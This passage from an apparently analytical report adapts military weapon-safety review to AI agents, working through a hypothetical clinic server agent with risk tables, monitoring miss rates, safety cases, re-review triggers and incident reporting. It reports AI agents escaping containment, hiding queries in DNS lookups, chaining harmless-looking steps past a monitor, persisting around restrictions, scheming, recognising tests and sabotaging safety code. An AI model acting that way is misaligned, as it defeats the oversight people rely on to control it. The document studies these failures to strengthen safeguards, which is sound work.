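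These results may not transfer directly to server administrators. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) cautions that much of the research uses artificial tasks, so the company should test its own staff. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests recording how long approvals take and how often people change or reject a request. It also suggests planting wrong requests, with a separate system to block them before they can do harm.

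Suppose the agent proposes five deletions a day, or 1,825 a year, and one in 1,000 is wrong. Without an approval step, the company can expect about 1.8 wrong deletions a year. If its administrators catch 13.6 percent of them, as Anthropic's testers did, the figure falls only to about 1.6. If they catch 90 percent, it falls to about 0.18, or roughly one every five and a half years. The value of an approval step depends almost entirely on the share of errors the administrators catch, which few companies have measured.

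### What could replace the missing analysis

Engineers can still analyze the ordinary software around a model, such as the program that records approvals, but they need substitutes for that analysis when they review the model itself. The table lists a proposed set of substitutes for each software criticality index, the number that combines severity with control.

| Index | Analysis of the ordinary software | Evidence about the model and its safeguards |
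|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | Enforced limits on permissions, monitoring with a measured miss rate, capability and behavior tests, attacks by outside testers, and a study of the model's inner workings |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | Enforced limits, measured monitoring, capability and behavior tests, and attacks by the developer's own testers |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | Enforced limits and behavior tests |
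| 4 | None | Basic behavior tests |
| 5 | None, once engineers confirm the rating | None |

These substitutes differ from Nagy's fourteen tasks, which mostly concern training data. A company that buys a general-purpose model can rarely examine that data, but it can test the model and restrict what it may do.

#### Limits on permissions

Enforced limits are the strongest substitute because they do not depend on the model behaving well. Ordinary software can refuse to delete any storage that a clinic has used in the past year, and an engineer can read and test every line of that software. Valiaveedu (2026), in *Operability and Functionality within Advanced Cyber Systems*, calls a simple conventional system that runs beside an opaque one a "Guardian Angel". The simple system reduces how much of the opaque one engineers have to evaluate in detail.

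Limits on an agent stop only what their designers thought to forbid. Several people interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked. Agents also tend to look for another route after a refusal. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that kept trying where earlier models had given up, and eventually found a way around a restriction. Engineers should therefore try to break the limits using the most persistent model available, because a newer model may get around limits that stopped an older one.

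#### Tested monitoring

A monitor can catch actions that no rule anticipated. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an automatic check mistakenly stopped only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions. But it missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9 to 30 percent.

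In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. This matters for the server agent, because "clean up the old storage" could mean several things. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) likewise cites a benchmark in which automated systems missed some overreach when instructions were deliberately ambiguous. A test set for a monitor should therefore include many vague instructions.

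Monitors also miss harm when they judge actions one at a time. OpenAI's internal model got past one control through a series of steps that could each look acceptable. The company responded with a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. But the test used a small set of known failures, so it is weaker evidence of how well the safeguards would catch new ones.

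A monitor must also be quick enough. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that when a model in training gained limited internet access in September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took 2.5 hours to stop the work. OpenAI now has a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Even that would be too slow if the server agent could erase an archive in five seconds, so deletions would stay in category 1 unless the monitor checked them before they ran.

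#### Adversarial testing

Adversarial testing, in which people or programs try to make the system fail, provides the best evidence of how an agent handles hidden instructions and can lead directly to repairs. Apollo Research attacked Anthropic's automatic check for two weeks, and Anthropic strengthened the check in response. When tested on attacks Anthropic had not seen, the strengthened check caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught.

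A test in which every attack fails can be weaker evidence than it appears. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against three Claude models with the automatic check, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. By the rule of three, 720 independent trials would put the success rate below about 0.4 percent. But if all ten runs of a scenario tend to end the same way, there are effectively only 72 trials, and the bound rises to about 4 percent. The testers had also refined their attacks against an older model, and attacks refined against the current one might succeed more often.

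#### Capability and behavior tests

Capability tests measure what a model can do, and behavior tests measure what it tends to do. Capability tests provide stronger evidence when a model fails them, because a model that cannot break into a server even with help is unlikely to do so by itself. Testers must make a serious effort to draw out the model's best performance, or they may mistake their own lack of skill for the model's lack of ability.

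Behavior tests are easy to repeat and can use thousands of realistic tasks, but they cover only situations that somebody has imagined. OpenAI's existing tests missed failures of its persistent internal model that appeared only when staff used it under monitoring.

Models that recognize tests are a more serious problem because their test results can understate how often they misbehave in real use. Suppose a model recognizes 80 percent of its tests and always behaves well in them, but misbehaves in 1 percent of the others. In 10,000 tests, it would fail about 20 times, a rate of 0.2 percent. In real use the rate would be 1 percent, five times as high.

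Improvements in test results are hard to interpret when a model may recognize that it is being tested. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method cut scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' wishes, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent in tests. A board should ask how much of such a drop comes from better behavior and how much from the model recognizing more of the tests.

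More realistic tests help. OpenAI replays records of its own coding sessions to measure a model's tendencies before letting it work outside its isolated research environment, according to 日本時事新聞. A developer can also compare the failure rate in tests with the rate its monitors find in real use. A much higher rate in real use would suggest that the tests are unrepresentative or that the model recognizes them. Neither method can rule out that a model behaves well only when someone might be watching, which is another reason to start with enforced limits.

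#### Interpretability

Interpretability research studies a model's inner workings, so it is the closest substitute for reading code. It could in principle reveal that a model had recognized a test or was concealing something, even when its output looked normal. But a finding about one pattern inside a model does not rule out harmful activity elsewhere in it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) mentions interpretability only as a source of qualitative understanding for a safety argument. For now, a board should treat interpretability findings as possible reasons to doubt a model, but not as a replacement for any other evidence.

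### Safety cases

This evidence still needs a safety case, which explains why it is enough. A safety case starts with a claim, such as "the agent cannot permanently destroy patient records", and then gives the argument for the claim and the evidence for each step. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, and other dangerous industries followed.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to advanced AI and distinguished four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy despite being able to cause one, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. The argument from controls probably suits the server agent best, because the agent can clearly delete files. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) soon proposed, mainly for models in internal use,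 that developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough.

OpenAI moved toward requiring safety cases in the fall of 2026. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described a related requirement that both the model and its safeguards undergo a safety review before the model moves from research to staff use and again before release. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold the model.

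A fixed list of tasks is the main alternative.

| | Safety case | Fixed task list |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | It can fit a new kind of model or safeguard | It goes out of date and may demand work that nobody can do |
| Ease of checking | Slow, because a reviewer must follow and challenge the whole argument | Quick, because a reviewer can see whether each task is complete |
| Danger of arguing to a wanted conclusion | High, because the author chooses which evidence to include | Lower, but a developer can complete every task and still miss a hazard |

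Feakins and colleagues, who study safety in established industries, want safety cases to stay flexible rather than become rigid standards. But they think AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" while using little of the method. In their view, AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model by reporting that testers found nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, not because it passed its tests. They also criticize one published example that gives evidence for a claim of no new cyberattack risk but doesn't argue that the evidence is sufficient.

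They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a formality for approving whatever the company has already built. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom they cite, thinks safety cases harm people's reasoning and would rather developers focus on collecting evidence. This worry is reasonable, because a person whose job is to write a convincing argument for a launch will probably find one, especially if the launch date is already public.

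A board can reduce the danger by using both methods. It could require a short list of tests, with no exceptions, and set the passing scores before anyone sees the results. The developer would then write a safety case explaining why those results are enough for this product. Someone with no stake in the launch should write the strongest case against it, and the official who decides should read both.

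### The server agent with and without approval

The company can now rate the agent's power to delete storage, using the loss of the $2 million archive, rated Critical, as an example. The table compares the agent without approval, with approval, and with approval plus two conventional safeguards. One safeguard keeps a locked copy of everything for 30 days, and the other blocks the deletion of anything a clinic has used in the past year.

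| | Without approval | With tested approval | With approval and both safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control category | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Index | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Analysis of ordinary software | Requirements, architecture, design and code | Requirements, architecture and design | Requirements and architecture |
| Tests of the agent | Mislabeled archives, vague instructions, attacks by an outside team, and a study of the model's inner workings | The same archives and instructions, and attacks by the company's own team | Mislabeled archives and vague instructions |
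| Tests of the safeguards | Miss rate and speed of the monitor | The same, plus planted wrong deletions | Planted wrong deletions, 300 attempts to get past each safeguard, and practice restoring files |
| Recorded risk if required work is missing | High | Serious | Medium |

Requiring administrators to approve deletions therefore reduces the work needed on the software and the model, but the company must also test how well the administrators catch errors. For example, it could plant 50 wrong deletion requests among the agent's real ones over three months. If the administrators caught 45, the measured catch rate would be 90 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be as low as 78 percent. Planting so many errors could also make the administrators more alert than usual, so the company should keep planting some after the test ends.

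The last row applies the military's fallback rule to the substitute evidence. An agent with no approval step would be rated High if nobody had measured its monitor's miss rate. It would no longer be rated High simply because it contains a neural network. Sign-off can also follow the military pattern. A product manager could accept a Medium risk, but a Serious risk would need a senior executive's signature and a High risk the chief executive's. A representative of the clinics should also have to agree to any Serious or High risk.

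Missing evidence about a safeguard has a larger effect, because it changes the category. If the company never tests its administrators, it cannot count their approval as a safeguard, and deletions return to category 1. The company would then have to do all the work in the first column, and the risk would be High until it finished. It therefore has a good reason to run the test, which costs much less than hiring an outside team to attack the agent.

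The locked copy may give the most protection for the effort. It doesn't depend on the judgment of a tired administrator, and it works whether the agent made an honest mistake, followed an attacker's instruction or behaved differently because it was no longer in a test. But it protects only against deletion. If the agent leaves the database open and thieves copy the records, a backup cannot make the records private again, so the agent's control of network settings needs its own rating and evidence.

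## Reviewing again before internal use, after changes and after incidents

The server agent's safety file describes one version of the model with one set of tools and safeguards. The developer may replace that version within weeks, and a clinic can connect new equipment at any time. Weapons change too, though more slowly, and the military has rules for when a board must review them again.

### What the military reviews again

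The boards review a joint weapon during design and before fielding, and again after any change that could affect safety. The Department of Defense limits the repeat review to the changed component and any other component whose safety the change affects. The program must still explain how the change affects the whole system, including any new way people will use it, but it may reuse old test results that still apply.

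If the Navy fitted the launcher with a new battery, the boards would examine the battery and the firing circuit it feeds, but they would not ask the program to repeat the tests that burn rockets in a fire pit. This saves a lot of work, and it is safe as long as engineers can trace which parts a change affects.

The file also reopens when a rating gets worse, as it did with the corroded interrupters. Under MIL-STD-882E, safety staff need a reliable way to learn about changes, such as taking part in the process that approves them. Engineers should also reassess the control categories of older software when a program connects it to a larger system. Giving an AI agent a new tool is a similar change.

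### Harm before release

It is sensible to require a weapon's review before fielding because most of the danger starts when troops receive the weapon, but an AI model can do damage while it is still in the laboratory.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some safeguards reduced to show the models' full ability. The models got around the controls that isolated them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. 日本時事新聞 reports that they used an internal software store to reach the internet and to leave files for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate.

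The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, so a review scheduled just before public release would never have examined it. Training runs and internal trials therefore need their own signed risk acceptance, as a Navy sea trial does.

OpenAI now divides a model's life into three stages, with a safety review of both the model and its safeguards before each move to the next stage.

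| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment with no internet connection | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | The internet, the company's Slack messages, source code and internal infrastructure | The model's alignment, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever customers connect to it | The model's alignment, filters and investigation of suspicious use |

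The move to staff use deserves the most attention. OpenAI treats it as a major change in risk because the model can now affect the systems the company uses to build and run its products. Before this step, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around restrictions and how easy it is to monitor. Before public release, it adds automated attacks and, for the most capable models, outside testing. It also reviews the alerts from staff use, which provide evidence about real behavior that takes little effort to collect.

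OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 already called for safeguards during development once a model reached the Critical level, whether or not the company meant to release it. But a model can cause trouble below that level, as the July incident suggests, so reviewing every model before staff use it is an improvement.

It is less clear who carries out these reviews. The Safety Advisory Group may check the decision at each stage, so a model could reach staff without the group looking at it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets Californian and European law, covers internal use only where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight. A board should ask for a signature at each of the three stages.

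### Why a small retraining can change behavior everywhere

The military can limit a repeat review only if reviewers can trace what a change affects. In a neural network, the same weights contribute to almost everything the model does, so training it to do one thing differently can also change how it does other things.

Betley and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Emergent Misalignment*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws but did not mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

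In one variation of the experiment, the training examples included a user asking for flawed code for a security class, and the model did not become hostile, so an engineer could not have predicted the result from the code alone. In another, the researchers trained a model to write flawed code only after a trigger phrase, and it misbehaved on other subjects only when the phrase appeared. Tests without the phrase would have missed this misbehavior.

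*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) reports a similar effect. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12 percent of trials. Ordinary safety training then made it behave well in conversation but not in some agentic tasks, so a board that repeated only the conversation tests would have passed it.

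These researchers chose training data that they expected to cause trouble, so their percentages don't measure how often ordinary updates go wrong. An ordinary update can still go wrong, as OpenAI's did on 25 April 2025, when it made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its standard tests and a trial with some users had looked good. A few expert testers had thought the model seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and went ahead with the release.

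For new weights, then, "the changed component" is the whole model, so the board should repeat all the behavior tests, including those on subjects the developer did not mean to change. This need not be slow. Suppose the file covers 50 kinds of behavior and the developer runs 300 independent trials of each, enough to show a failure rate below about 1 percent if none fails. At the 60 cents per trial estimated earlier, the 15,000 trials would cost $9,000. The tests would catch a change as large as the one Betley and colleagues found, unless the change depended on a trigger or the model detected that it was being tested.

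The military rule still works for the ordinary software around the model. New weights do not change how a backup system copies files, so engineers can keep using their existing evidence that the backups restore correctly.

### Five triggers for another review

A developer and its customers can more easily follow a rule that lists the events requiring a new review, if each is an event somebody is sure to notice. If the rule instead calls for review after any "significant change", people are likely to argue each time about whether a change is significant.

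| Trigger | Example for the server agent | What to examine again |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The developer replaces the model with an updated version | All behavior tests, and any safeguard the model might get around |
| New tools or permissions | A clinic connects its vaccine refrigerator alarms | The hazard list, and the control category of each function the tool affects |
| A new class of customer | The company starts selling to emergency rooms | Severity, amount of use, and who represents the people at risk |
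| A jump in ability | The model can find software flaws that it used to miss | Limits on permissions, security and the conditions for staff use |
| An incident or near miss | The agent leaves a database open | The hazard itself, and every other hazard with the same cause |

The developer will notice new weights, but only the customer may know about the refrigerator alarms. A contract could require the customer to report new tools, but people forget contracts. It would be better for the agent's ordinary software to refuse any connection not on the approved list.

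A jump in ability is the hardest trigger to define. Before training, the developer should choose the tests and the scores that count as a jump, then run the tests both during training and at the end. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. It had previously required monitoring only for certain training and tests. A trigger should change the safeguards while the model is still in development, as this finding did.

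But a trigger based only on hacking or biology would miss important changes. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, its safety chief said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and the company had to balance this against unauthorized behavior. Persistence is useful in an agent that administers servers, but it can lead the agent to work around a restriction. The list of tested abilities should therefore include how long a model keeps trying after a refusal.

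### Forty-five days against a monthly release

Military boards get a data package at least 45 days before they meet. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September 2026, when *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) mentioned it. OpenAI planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October but shelved it. It then announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November, according to the dated list on its *Safety* page, and released GPT-6.2 Astra the same month.

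On the military timetable, OpenAI would have had to submit the review package for GPT-6 Cyber by 21 September. The day before, an OpenAI agent in training had found a way onto the internet, and the company was about to rebuild some of its safeguards. A board would have spent 45 days reading about safeguards that OpenAI was replacing. Because OpenAI had two releases in November, the board would also have had two packages to review at once.

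Developers should probably release the most dangerous models less often, and a company that cannot wait six weeks for a review of a model with Critical hacking abilities has probably set its launch date too early. But many updates are small, and some fix safety problems. Making a fix for a dangerous fault wait 45 days for review would prolong the danger.

The military holds some reviews by call or correspondence instead of in person. An AI board could also vary the reviewer and the time.

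| Level | Kind of change | Reviewer | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | Ordinary software that affects no permission or safeguard | A safety engineer outside the product team | One day |
| Delegated | New weights with no new tools or dangerous abilities, and no worse results on the full set of tests | Two board members | One week |
| Full | A jump in ability, a weaker safeguard, a serious incident or a release of the weights | The whole board and outside assessors | About 45 days |

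The times are only suggestions. The first of the arrangement's two weaknesses is that product teams will want the lowest level of review. Someone outside the team should choose the level, and the board should examine a random sample of the routine and delegated reviews to check for misclassified changes.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose each of ten updates raises the agent's failure rate by 10 percent, too little for the tests to detect between one version and the next. The final rate would be about 2.6 times the original. Reviewers should compare each version with the last one that had a full review, and hold a full review at least once a year even if nothing has triggered one.

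Developers can also release a model in stages. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both release some models to selected partners first. A delegated review might be enough for a release to 50 partners whom the developer knows and monitors, while the full board prepares for the general release. The partner release should still have its own signed acceptance.

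### Reporting incidents

A board cannot review a model again after an incident if nobody tells it about the incident. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got past restrictions on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that the company did not tell the Australian authorities until September and that it found no evidence that the agent had seen individual patients' records. The Australian prime minister called the timing and manner of the notice unacceptable, according to *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后* (罗, 2026). By mid-September, OpenAI had found about 24 incidents of bad behavior by its agents and had notified dozens of outside organizations. It expected a complete search to take months longer.

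Several governments have set deadlines for such reports. The table lists the deadlines in California's law and the European code as adopted in 2025, and in New York's law as amended in 2026. A developer should check for later changes before relying on these deadlines.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls, if this materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
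| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, for large developers | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours after determining that one has occurred |
| The EU code of practice, for companies that sign it and whose models pose "systemic risk" under the AI Act | Serious incidents involving the model | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

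New York's duty is therefore not yet in force. Most categories under California's duty require a death or injury, which leaves a gap that matters for review. The Medicare incident injured nobody, so it would count only if the agent had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether it did. The July break-in at Hugging Face looks closer to the European category for cybersecurity breaches, which has a five-day deadline.

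The deadlines also start only when the developer knows about the incident. A company that finds a June incident in September can still report it on time, and a company that never searches its logs doesn't have to report the incidents it misses. Regulators could reduce this problem by also requiring regular searches. California takes a step toward this by asking the largest developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

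A review board should set a much lower threshold than these laws do. The Navy's explosives reports mostly concerned minor mishaps, and a minor mishap can reveal the same fault as a disaster. OpenAI's policy is broader than the law requires. The company investigates safeguard failures whether or not they cause harm, and any employee may propose making an incident public. If staff disagree about publication, the Safety Advisory Group decides. The policy would be stronger if every such report also went to the outside assessors.

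### Stopping a model and recalling it

The Navy can order crews away from a launcher. OpenAI had to take a similar step after the incident of 20 September, when an agent in training was trying to identify the author of an article. Ordinary searches failed, so the agent sent questions to an outside chatbot by hiding them in the messages that computers use to look up internet addresses. It first tested this method by asking for the capital of France.

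The monitoring system raised an alert quickly, but the run continued for hours. According to 罗, the automatic shutdown had failed and staff were confused about whether to pause the run. Earlier attempts to use the same route had gone unflagged, and the system meant to detect such messages did not cover that training environment. A review that confirmed only that OpenAI had a monitor and an automatic shutdown would have missed these failures. The board needs to see a practice shutdown in each environment where the model runs.

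From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. It added barriers at two independent layers and decided to start a new training run instead of continuing with the model involved. This was its second pause in three months, and the company expected to need more, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*.

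OpenAI's new 35-second halt system removes one cause of the delay. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system connects to all the company's research computing that runs models, so a stop does not depend on whether a researcher remembered to write one into a program. If the halt system itself fails, the models stop too. Ideally, the launcher's interrupter would work the same way and disconnect the igniters whenever it lost power.

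The 35 seconds begin only after someone decides to pause the work. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue alerts within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and its teams then had up to 30 minutes to show that a serious alert was false before they had to pause the work, so a model could run for an hour after detection before anyone ordered a pause. A faster switch would have helped little on 20 September unless staff had also known they were supposed to use it.

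Stopping a model that customers rely on also causes harm. If the developer switched off the server agent without warning, 40 clinics might have nobody ready to repair their records system. The developer should therefore record in the file what would replace the agent, such as an earlier version or administrators working by hand, and practice the change. It also has to keep the earlier version available.

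Reviewing a model again after release does not work for open weights, because the developer cannot recall downloaded copies, see how people use them, repair them or order a halt. The review before publication is therefore the last one that can prevent harm. The board should test the model with its safeguards removed and after the kind of retraining a capable attacker could do, and rate the risk over all the years people might use it.

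Open weights do help safety review. A company that runs its own copy of a model can keep the version it tested for as long as it likes, whereas an online service may withdraw it. Outside researchers can also study the model without the developer's permission. These benefits can justify publishing a model whose worst uses would do little harm. The developer of a more dangerous model could first offer it as an online service for several months, so that any serious problem would appear while a recall was still possible.

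### Reopening the server agent's file

Suppose the server company approved its agent in January. The second hazard on its list was that the agent could leave the records database open to the internet after a repair, and the company rated a theft of the records Critical. The agent opens about 400 repair connections a year. It had never left one open in 12,000 trials, which put the rate below 1 in 4,000 connections. The company also estimated a 1 in 200 chance that thieves would find an open connection before somebody closed it. Multiplying these figures gave a risk of theft of about 1 in 2,000 a year. That probability is Remote, which for a Critical hazard makes the risk Medium, and the product manager accepted it.

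In March the developer updates the weights, but the tests for the update do not cover repair connections. In May an administrator finds a repair connection that has been open for nine hours. The logs show that nobody used it, so there has been no mishap. The company still revokes the agent's permission to open connections, and its administrators open them by hand while engineers investigate.

The engineers find that, since the update, the agent has left 2 of 80 connections open. At that rate it would leave ten open each year, and the risk of theft would be about 1 in 20. That makes the hazard Probable and the risk High. Two failures are too few for a precise estimate, but even the low end of the plausible range, about 1 in 165, would make the risk Serious. The product manager's signature no longer covers the risk. To restore the permission as it was, the company would need the chief executive's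 signature and the agreement of the clinics' representative.

A better option is a small conventional program that closes every repair connection after 30 minutes, whatever the agent does. If the program works in 300 tests, engineers can claim that it fails less than once in 100 attempts. The risk then falls back to about 1 in 2,000 a year, if thieves almost never find a connection in its first half hour, and the product manager may accept the risk again.

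The rest of the file also needs attention, because the new weights could have changed more than this one habit.

- Engineers can keep the evidence that deleted files restore correctly from the locked copies, since the backup system has not changed.
- They must repeat the attempts to get past the deletion safeguards, because the agent made the earlier ones with the old weights.
- They should plant some wrong deletion requests again, in case the new version explains its requests more persuasively and the administrators catch fewer errors.
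- They should rerun the tests with vague instructions and mislabeled archives.

The company also has to tell the developer, whose other customers may have exposed databases too. The developer can search for those databases, warn the customers and add repair connections to the tests for every later version. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI similarly built new tests from incidents in real use after its own failures. The three AI rules would probably not require a report, because nobody was harmed, but the company should check whether health privacy law does. Either way, it should tell the clinics, because their patients' records were exposed for nine hours.
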